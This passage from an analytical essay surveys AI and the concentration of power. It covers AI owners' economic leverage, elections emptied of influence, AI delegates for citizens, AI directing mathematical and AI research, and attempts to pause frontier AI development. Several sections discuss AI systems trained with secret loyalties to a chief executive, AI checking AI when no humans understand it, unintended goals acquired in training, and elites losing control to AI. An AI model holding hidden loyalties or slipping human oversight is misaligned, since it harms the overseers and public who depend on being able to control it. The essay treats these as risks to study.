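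The argument about adoption could still hold if AI improves, but it assumes that AI has to enter the economy through existing organisations. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, quotes a test that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, devised for another purpose. An AI system would receive $100,000 and three months to design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate a price and sell the result. A company run by a system that could do this would have no old building to rearrange and no staff to retrain. Institutions can stop it where the law requires a licence, but elsewhere the slowness of established firms would give it time to take their customers.

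### Who gains from talk of inevitability

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024) accuse researchers who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) of relying on technological determinism, the view that people cannot steer technology. One of their examples is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that, unless technological development stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability. Researchers who think this way usually propose speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody has shown why such fine control over dozens of connected technologies would be easier than a ban.

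They also find it unclear whether these researchers believe technology cannot be stopped or simply do not want to stop it. Some in the field would regard a future without advanced technology as a catastrophe, even if people lived in it peacefully for a billion years. Anyone who believes that has a reason to dismiss a ban before asking whether it would work.

Cremer and Kemp concede that Dafoe's theory of competition is more sophisticated, but they doubt it covers every case. They cite a 1976 treaty against using weather as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research. They also point out that early water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. Factory owners adopted steam anyway because they could put the engines in towns full of people desperate for work.

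The water mills show that the best engineering is not always adopted. They are weaker evidence against the idea that competition drives the choice of technology, because an owner who moved to town for cheap labour was trying to beat his rivals. The owners chose steam for their own reasons, but anyone who stayed by the river may have found it hard to remain in business.

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that people who build AI also create the belief that nobody can stop it. He thinks that when technology leaders say progress is unstoppable, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". In his account, the belief attracts investors and researchers and makes governments reluctant to regulate. Money then goes to the largest models, while other kinds of AI research are underfunded. This funding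 makes the prediction come true, whether or not it was accurate at first.

O'Sullivan's complaint resembles Habermas's view of technology as ideology, but O'Sullivan can point to particular people. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Within days Altman had returned and most of the board had left. O'Sullivan concludes that profit decided the matter. People certainly decided it, but the board could not enforce its decision even though it had the legal authority to dismiss Altman. The episode therefore also shows how little formal power may achieve against investors and staff who want to continue.

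He also gives examples of AI projects that are accountable to someone other than a large company. The First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada treats data as the shared property of a community, which must consent to its use. Some trade unions have negotiated rules for the software used to manage their members. O'Sullivan wants citizens' assemblies with real authority over uses such as facial recognition, and observes that people can debate transport policy without understanding how an engine works.

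But a claim that benefits people can still be true. A company that profits from the belief in a race may really be in one, and its motives are no evidence either way. O'Sullivan also describes superintelligence as a horizon that has kept receding since the middle of the twentieth century, but the rapid progress of AI since he wrote has made that description much less persuasive. His better point is that somebody authorised each data centre and each investment. Those people could have decided otherwise, at least for a time, and we can ask them to explain their decisions.

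### An economy with very few owners

Carvalho worries more about the owners of AI than about AI escaping their control. He asks "who controls those who control the AI" and describes a future in which nobody controls them. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He describes a chain of economic mechanisms that could strengthen one another, but offers no formal model of this outcome.

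The chain starts with governments that feel they have no alternative. The United States fears falling behind China, and rich countries have promised pensions and health care that they cannot pay for without faster growth. Governments therefore exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, and protect their secrets as if they were weapons. These advantages let the companies buy up their suppliers and many of their customers, until they have absorbed a large part of the economy in what Carvalho calls an AI black hole.

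Firms that remain independent face what economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose an accounting firm pays its staff $6 million a year. It leases an AI system for $1 million, dismisses the staff and reorganises its work around the system. The next year the supplier asks for $5 million. Hiring accountants again would cost at least $6 million, plus recruitment and training, so the firm pays, and most of what it saved goes to the supplier. The firm could switch if five suppliers were competing, but not if there were only two and they tacitly agreed to keep prices high. A supplier in this position could also cut off service to punish a firm or a country. Carvalho compares this to a national strike.

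Income would also become much harder to tax. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars, pays taxes on the business and uses the profit to hire cooks and gardeners, who pay taxes too. Carvalho imagines the family converting the factory to make robots, which then cook, build and grow food on its land. The family no longer sells anything or pays anyone, so the state has nothing to tax. Feudal lords lived among their workers and owed them protection, but this family would hardly need to know anyone outside its household.

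Meanwhile, other people might become less capable. If an AI system outperforms 85% of programmers instead of 50%, fewer students will learn programming, so the same system will outperform an even larger share of the next generation. Companies will then automate more, and fewer skilled people will be left to learn from.

The beginning of this chain is easier to support than the end. According to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, a political science preprint, AI's computing needs have already concentrated capital further and given technology companies a stronger interest in capturing their regulators. The black hole depends on AI staying expensive to develop. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model in January 2025, Carvalho acknowledged that the leading companies might have less power over their customers than he feared.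 But cheap AI would not help workers keep their bargaining power, because a small company can replace its staff as easily as a large one can.

Carvalho wants competition authorities to limit how much control any company accumulates, even when its prices are low. He also wants some legislators to be chosen by lot and other rich countries to develop their own AI. But he writes that slowing the technology down would be unwise and nearly impossible. Cremer and Kemp would presumably call this claim determinism. Carvalho thinks people can do little about whether AI arrives but have a great deal of choice about who will own it.

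### Elections that no longer bind anyone

In Carvalho's scenario, democratic institutions break. *Extreme power concentration* (Rose Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could gain as much power while those institutions stay in place. Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that power is still fairly widely spread. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

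She expects that to change because AI would let powerful people act without anyone else's cooperation, as Kulveit and colleagues also argue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, she added that money would buy results faster, since a company that wants a million more workers could copy AI systems instead of recruiting people.

In her example, the United States still holds elections, and nobody has taken away the vote or changed the constitution. But party committees choose the candidates with the help of AI systems run by large technology companies, and the systems favour candidates who suit the companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidates compete over who will pay voters the most, and people are satisfied because they are getting richer. A small group decides on foreign policy and investment and influences what everyone else reads and believes.

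Hadshar accepts that strong institutions may explain why Norway stayed democratic despite its oil, but another possible explanation she gives is that Norway relies less on oil revenue. She puts oil at roughly 30% of state revenue in Norway, about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If this explanation is right, a state that got all its revenue from AI would be in more danger than any of them. Three rough figures are too little evidence to choose between the two explanations, and the Gulf states were not democracies before they found oil.

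Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that almost nobody wants this future, including most people who are powerful now. Hadshar answered that people may not see it coming. Voters would be worrying about their incomes, a war, or whether AI systems should have rights. It would be hard to find out who had the best models, or to tell ordinary lobbying from a permanent loss of power. The winners might also make everyone else rich enough not to object. All of this is plausible, but it requires journalists, rival companies and foreign governments to fail at the same time, and some of them would have a lot to lose.

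In this America a voter has no more influence than she would under a literal technocracy, because her vote changes nothing important. Unlike in a literal technocracy, though, people still direct society, because if the group at the top decided to end a war or spend the money for new data centres on hospitals, it would happen. Politics would also continue, since the group would have to bargain over its own disagreements and would make binding decisions about who gets what for everybody else.

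The two dangers therefore call for partly different remedies. Hadshar suggests auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, in case a company's chief executive has trained them to serve him on his signal. Such an audit could prevent a coup, but it would do little about a slow, unplanned loss of influence.

### Using AI to strengthen political institutions

The political economist Andrew Hall thinks the same technology could help voters hold those who govern them accountable. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he argues that representatives in democracies have long been able to neglect their voters because hardly anyone has time to watch them. Local newspapers help, and studies of American politics have found that legislators work harder where the press covers them closely. Hall would give every citizen an AI delegate that works constantly. It would follow the school board, point out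 decisions that affect the citizen's family, claim benefits, comment on proposed regulations and suggest how to vote.

He organises the work into three layers. AI must first give people good political information, then represent them faithfully, and finally operate under rules that stop its makers from abusing it. He does not expect AI to end politics, because many conflicts are about values and "no amount of intelligence can undo" them.

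Hall has tested parts of the idea and found problems. AI models advised left-wing voters in Japan to support the Communist Party, apparently because they could read the party's website but few of the established newspapers. Agents that he gave dull, repetitive tasks increasingly voiced Marxist grievances, which suggests that a delegate might not keep its owner's views. An agent that recommended votes to shareholders did about as well as professional advisers, but it often changed its recommendations when the proposals were slightly reworded. When he asked a group of agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing done.

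Hall regards these as design problems that engineers can solve by experimenting in low-stakes settings. Ownership is a harder problem because the delegate runs on a company's computers, and the company can change it at any time. A citizen who asks it to file a complaint against that company cannot be sure that it will. Hall wants a legal duty of loyalty to the user, along with technical means of detecting a breach. He also suggests that a company could promise to accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its work, on condition that its competitors do the same.

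If this worked, it would answer Hadshar's worry that voters will not understand what is happening. Voters would still have nothing to withhold from those in power. They can learn from a delegate that a small group controls foreign policy, but someone has to be able to act on that, and Hall admits that companies rarely give up power unless they must. His proposal would therefore be most useful while governments still depend on their citizens' work and taxes.

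### Whether people can steer fast enough

Most of the evidence that people steer technology comes from periods when technology changed more slowly. The standard bicycle took 19 years and the electric factory about 40. Hall estimates that Europe needed roughly two centuries to deal with the disruption that followed the printing press, and doubts that we have that long with AI. In Britain, the share of men working in agriculture fell from 61% in 1700 to 29% in 1840, according to figures Carvalho quotes. Universal suffrage and the welfare state, which he credits with preventing a catastrophe, came even later.

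Hadshar suspects that laws, courts and social norms work at the speed of the people who developed them, and may not work at the speed of AI. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that people lose influence faster than they can respond. They first have to notice the loss and then get a government to act, while those who are gaining influence try to win the government over.

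Narayanan and Kapoor reply that institutions set much of the pace of adoption. If a hospital needs ten years to adopt a system, patients and regulators have that long to object. This argument is convincing for hospitals, but less so for an army in an arms race or a company that uses its own AI in its own laboratory.

Faster change, however, would weaken the public's control of technology well before it weakened a chief executive's or a president's, because organising millions of people takes longer than giving an order. The McCormick company could choose its machines in a few months, whereas workers took decades to win the right to vote. Faster change would therefore tend to produce the kind of elite that Carvalho and Hadshar describe.

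### Whether the elite would stay in control

That elite would depend on AI for its income, information and security. Accounts of how it could rule usually assume that the AI obeys. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post with the same title as Hadshar's article, states the assumption explicitly, supposing that "we're lucky and the alignment problem gets solved". If the problem isn't solved, the owners might have no more control than anybody else.

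Even a fairly obedient system would be hard to supervise. Hadshar points out that if one company is far ahead, its AI may be the only tool that can check its AI, so an army that buys from the company might have no independent way to check the system. The company's owners would have the same problem once they had dismissed the staff who understood the systems. If nobody in government can detect a secret loyalty, the chief executive may also be unable to detect one that an employee added, or an unintended goal that the system acquired in training.

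Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she distinguishes rule by a few people from rule by AI mainly to keep the analysis simple, and that many of the same forces could lead to either. An elite might give the orders at first but end up like the modern king in Kulveit's comparison, with a formal title to something it no longer controlled.

Its members would have strong reasons to prevent this. They could buy systems from several suppliers, have the systems check one another, and employ people who understand the systems well enough to overrule them. But then they would depend on those people, who could bargain, leak secrets or refuse to cooperate, as officials and soldiers always could.

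## How much scientific and AI research is now directed by AI

Owners who want to keep control of AI will need people who can tell when it is wrong and choose a different course. Research is a good place to look for such people, because AI advanced very quickly there in 2026 and researchers often record who did what.

Directing research involves four jobs, which a company that wants a cheaper battery might divide among its staff. A technician does the work of mixing a coating and testing it. Someone reads the result and chooses the next experiment, in this case which coating to test tomorrow. Someone has already chosen the problem, deciding to study batteries rather than, say, insulation for houses. And someone decides what is built and released, including whether the factory makes the battery and who can buy it. That last decision is the most political because it affects people outside the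 laboratory. People could leave the other three jobs to AI and research would still be under human direction, provided that they understood their options well enough to choose.

### Doing the work

In mathematics, AI now does most of the work on some very hard problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and confirmed it the next day.

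AI had needed even less help with a famous problem in computer science a month earlier. A 3-SAT problem asks whether any combination of n yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, so each extra choice doubles the work. Faster methods existed, but according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis the exponent always had to grow in proportion to n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than in proportion to n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, with "no human input". It produced 14 million tokens (fragments of words) in the process, roughly the length of a hundred long novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

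In a similar case from physics, Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who became a science writer, publicly challenged AI companies to carry out a calculation from his old field. Physicists knew how to do it in principle, but it required a forbidding amount of computation. Claude had done it a month later, as von Hippel (2026) recounts in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*.

Inside AI companies, people are still more involved. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research, with people still involved, but had not significantly accelerated that research overall.

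At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sounded more enthusiastic, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between 13 October and 18 November.

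The two accounts need not conflict. The October finding was about whether AI had sped up the research as a whole, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining what had contributed to the laboratory's gains. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing much of the research just to keep progress at its old pace. Practice may also have changed between the two statements. And a company has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and successful in a newspaper interview, so neither account deserves complete trust. Neither account establishes who directs the research either, since one person who decides what a thousand code changes are for may have more influence than the thousand people who check them.

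### Choosing the next experiment

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's description of how he and Claude divided the work on the proof. Alpöge had seen that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified version of the problem. He guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, and from then on Claude made many of the decisive suggestions. One of them, about how many times to repeat an operation, was so unexpected that he thought it would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Near the end, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me".

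The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that the proof required months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that current AI could not have found it alone.

An earlier attempt offers some support for this. In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic staff member who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the nontrivial zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. The staff member left the mathematical choices to the model and mostly contributed encouragement. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes about 650 failed ideas and about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task. Claude did not prove the hypothesis,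 but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the 41.6% that mathematicians had shown.

AI failed without a mathematician in the summer and succeeded with one in November, but the comparison is not clean because the models and the known mathematics had both advanced by then. Alpöge's own timeline starts on 6 October with a result from OpenAI. The 3-SAT algorithm also shows that AI does not always need a guide to make a great discovery. Marcus is probably right about how this proof came about, but we can infer little from that about how the next one will.

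Single discoveries are poor evidence of a general ability to direct research, since nobody publicises the failed attempts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability directly, using eight open-ended problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Human experts and AI models could only describe experiments and interpret the results. The same separate AI system wrote the code for every participant and ran it on a single chip. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

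The models and experts were scored by how much computing they needed to reach the same result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, which is equivalent to needing about 17 hours of computing where an expert needed 40. Because there were only eight problems, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

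This efficiency used to double about every 14 months. Since December 2025 it has doubled every three months, a pace that would multiply it by 16 in a year. The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, or risen about 1.8-fold a year, with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which AI reaches a good result is therefore improving much faster than the quality of its final results.

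The problems also suited AI because each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of them, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. The second figure is unfair to the model because the experts always had a score, and with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. Still, one would expect a drop, and real research often has no agreed measure of success, so someone has to invent one.

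The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first repeated the same run to see how much the results varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated a run.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by using an AI model to compare 540 submissions with the published literature. None contained a new component. Most of the more efficient attempts combined known methods, and the less efficient ones mostly adjusted a standard recipe. The experts did not invent anything either, so these results do not show that AI can only optimise. Of the experts' submissions, 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% changed the structure of one. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for anybody to do much more.

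AI now chooses experiments at least as well as good human researchers when a score quickly shows whether a choice was right. It is much less clear whether AI does as well without one. How much of science AI directs therefore probably depends on how much of it can be scored. Mathematics is unusually easy to score because Lean can check proofs.

### Choosing the problem

People chose nearly all the problems that made AI research famous in 2026. In a passage in Fernando Borretti's essay *Re: Riemann* (2026), Alpöge wrote that he had secretly planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. Von Hippel picked his calculation because he had attempted something similar. Even the 3-SAT model, which had no human input on the core of its algorithm, was answering a question that computer scientists had asked 27 years earlier.

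Claude's progress on the zeros comes closest to a counterexample. The member of staff asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude produced a result that nobody had requested. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Axios (*AI is changing math*, 2026) that this work showed AI doing interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". That is fair, but Claude found the question while working on a problem it had been given, and mathematicians had been trying to raise the same percentage for decades. Like a doctoral student who fails to prove the main theorem but improves an old bound, Claude showed initiative without setting the direction of the field.

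Nobody has measured how well AI chooses research problems. Jaffe and Sherburn count this as part of good research judgement but left it out of their test, and they warn that it may be improving more slowly than the part they tested. It is hard to test because it can take decades to learn whether a problem was a good choice, and because the answer depends on what people want. A model might correctly predict that a year's work on batteries would produce more papers than a year's work on a rare disease, but the choice between them would still depend on how much the patients matter.

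AI can influence what researchers study without making the choice itself. If it solves problems whose solutions can be scored quickly in weeks, and other problems in years, researchers and their funders have a strong reason to prefer the first kind. A hospital might study which drug lowers blood pressure, because a machine can measure blood pressure every minute, and neglect why patients stop taking the drug. This would be reverse adaptation in Winner's sense, because the research agenda would reflect what AI does well.

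The number of results people want could have a similar effect. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October 2026. Alpöge could spend years thinking about one problem, but people who want hundreds of results cannot give each question that much thought. They might take a list from an old collection of open problems, or name a field and let AI find the questions. They would then choose what to study only in the broadest terms.

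### Understanding the results

Choosing what to study next usually requires understanding recent findings, and people have fallen behind in understanding them. The 3-SAT paper, for example, appeared on Hexagon, a website for mathematical research that labels papers by how they were produced. The paper's labels are "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts".

AI now also does some of the checking. Lean can confirm that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones, but someone also has to check that the theorem in the Lean file matches the one in the paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's paper, AI models made this comparison for the 3-SAT result. People can rely on a result checked this way without understanding its proof, but they cannot get new ideas from the proof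 until somebody has studied how it works.

Mathematicians may eventually understand the Riemann proof. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days, but Alpöge expected the argument to become much simpler soon. Williams expects mathematicians to spend months studying it, and writes that it is too long and rough to say yet whether its ideas will help in other areas of mathematics.

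Many experts want to understand the proof of such a famous conjecture, but most of OpenAI's 706 results will attract far fewer readers. People may therefore catch up in understanding AI's most famous discoveries but fall further behind on the rest.

### Deciding what is built and released

The public evidence suggests that people still decide which AI models to build and when to release them. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the cycle of improvement runs by itself, and that he said people would keep oversight of it. AI systems help to design new models, tune their settings, generate training data and find faults. These tasks all involve carrying out research or choosing experiments.

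Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) suggests that this boundary is less firm. It states that AI agents already control part of the computing capacity used to develop the next Gemini models. How much this matters depends on what the agents are allowed to do with that capacity. If they schedule experiments that people have approved, they are only choosing the order of the work. But if they can take computing time from one project and give it to another, they are partly deciding what Google will build, even if a manager later approves the release.

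The four jobs are passing to AI at very different speeds. In May 2026 an OpenAI model became the first language model to settle a moderately well-known mathematical problem, and the Riemann proof came six months later. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that such a proof might come in 2050, even with AI's help. Models overtook the experts at choosing experiments in Jaffe and Sherburn's test during 2026. There are only anecdotes of AI choosing problems, and hardly any evidence that it is taking over decisions about what is built and released. Those two jobs could still pass to AI, because a manager's decisions depend on what the manager knows, and more and more of that comes from AI.

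Testing whether managers can tell good advice from bad would help show whether the power to decide had passed to AI. Counting signatures would not, because managers would still be signing, and a high approval rate could simply mean that the advice was good. Suppose a company's AI makes 1,000 recommendations a year about which models to train and release, and managers reject 5% of them. The company could secretly add 50 recommendations that its own experts know to be seriously flawed, and cancel any approved ones before anyone acted on them. If the managers rejected 40 of the 50, they would be exercising judgement. If they rejected only two or three, which is also about 5%, their approval would not indicate whether a recommendation was good, and AI would in effect be making the decision.

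Such a test could include only flaws that someone can recognise, so good results would not prove that the managers would notice subtler ones, though bad results would be hard to dismiss.

Rejecting a recommendation also has to have an effect. The company could track every rejected project for a year and count how many came back under another name or went ahead because a competitor was doing the same thing. If most did, the managers would still be able to judge projects but could no longer stop the ones they rejected. They would have lost control because of competition, not AI, and the company would be closer to literal technocracy than if they had simply trusted the machine.

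## Whether governments and companies can still slow or redirect AI

Countries, like companies, can lose control of their direction to competition. To find out whether this has happened with AI, we can ask whether anyone has the power to slow or redirect it, whether they use that power, and whether using it changes the outcome. For example, a town council may have the power to close a street to lorries and may put up the signs, but the town will be just as noisy if the lorries take the next street.

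The outcome of a decision is the hardest part to judge, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Outcomes are easier to judge for older technologies, whose results have had decades to appear.

### Three technologies that societies held back

In the 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests was turning up in milk and in children's teeth. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China did not sign, but France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974 and China in 1980. These steps made milk safer but hardly slowed the development of weapons, which continued with underground tests. The treaty allowed those partly because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. About three quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear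 tests in history took place underground, most of them after the treaty.

A treaty banning all nuclear explosions opened for signature in 1996. It has never come into force, because the United States and several other countries whose ratification is required have not ratified it. Yet in the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion. By then the main nuclear powers could study their weapons with computer simulations and data from earlier tests, so they gave up little by stopping.

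Biological weapons show what can happen when one country stops and its rival does not. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. His advisers considered germs unreliable on the battlefield, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union signed the international ban of 1972, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The United States kept to its decision and did not suffer for it, but the world did not end up with fewer biological weapons.

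Restraint has been more successful with editing the genes of human embryos in ways that their descendants would inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) found in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly allowed it. Few parents need the technique, since most couples with an inherited disease can have their embryos screened instead. Countries also don't expect rivals that use it to gain a military or commercial advantage over them in the near future.

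These cases show that people sometimes hold back a technology they are able to use. They also fit Dafoe's theory that competition decides how long restraint can last. Countries kept to their decisions when they gave up little by stopping, or when others could easily detect a violation. Restraint is harder with AI in both respects, because AI could bring large profits and military advantages, and because a satellite photograph of a data centre can't show what the chips inside are computing.

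### A model that a government took offline

Governments have power over AI companies. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company took both offline the same day, ABC News reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). It had released Fable 5 to the public only that week.

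The order was the strongest step the American government had yet taken to restrict access to advanced AI, and it needed no new law. Anthropic complained that the order did not specify the security concern. The company said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The government used its power to change who could use the models, at least for a time. Its order did not stop Anthropic from developing better ones, and in November the company released a successor, Fable 5.2, to the general public. The episode shows that a government can interrupt the sale of AI within hours, but it provides little evidence about whether one can slow the research. It also makes it difficult for officials in Washington to argue that they have no influence over what these companies do.

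Ten days before the order, President Donald Trump had signed a separate executive order that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release, if the companies chose to take part.

### Appeals to slow down

Some people who build AI think nobody yet has the means to slow all of it down. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The number of signatories later rose to 1,386. The letter warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. It said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together.

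The letter's signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The request was cautious, since people could build the tools and never use them. One signatory added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a badly run effort could make matters worse.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, replied that the companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down.

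Sacks was right that no law requires a company to train its next model. But the employees' letter had already given the usual answer, that a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Sacks's reply is a fair answer to a company that has done nothing, but it doesn't help one that would stop if its rivals did.

At the end of September, six AI companies went to the White House and signed a voluntary agreement with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

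The agreement may improve how companies check their models, but it did not commit them to delaying anything they had planned to build. Google made all four of its Gemini 4 releases in the next seven weeks.

### What a six-week delay achieves

The best evidence so far of what a company can do alone is Anthropic's decision, announced on 30 November, to postpone pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, as explaining that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and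 rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Anthropic had the power to delay and used it, but the effect may have been very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

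The group's model simulates a leading AI company, where researchers, AI systems and experiments on the company's chips produce better methods. Better methods and more chips produce more capable AI, which then does more of the research and chooses better experiments. The forecasters run the simulation with many different assumptions and record when AI reaches certain milestones. One is a "superhuman AI researcher" that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A later milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything and could automate nearly all office work. To estimate a restriction's effect, the forecasters add it to the simulation and see how much later the milestones arrive.

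Postponing pretraining slows a company's AI research very little because the rest of the research continues. If the new model would have made research 5% faster than the current one does, a company that gets it 42 days late loses 5% of 42 days' work, or about two days. During the delay, its staff can keep improving the methods they will use when training starts.

Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. If the company applied this wait to every model, it would slow progress more than a single delay would, because each model helps to build the next one. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed the much stronger measure of limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of a company's computing. Such research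 takes 64% in their example of how a company might divide its computing today.

| Restriction | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, and 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months to a superhuman AI researcher, and 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all office work |
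| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays would be limited because researchers would keep using the best AI model already available to them, which would be only slightly worse than the one they were waiting for.

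These figures are rough. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admitted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the model had recently been badly wrong. METR, an organisation that measures AI's abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The forecasters concluded that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecast had given this a probability below 4%. METR's estimate is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Google had reported no significant acceleration of its own research.

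The forecasters also favour a much longer slowdown, so they have some reason to find short ones inadequate. However, Lifland said the estimate of two to three days was probably slightly too low. If the next big advance could come only from a new pretraining run, the delay could be close to the full six weeks. Even that would be short, and Anthropic's competitors were still working.

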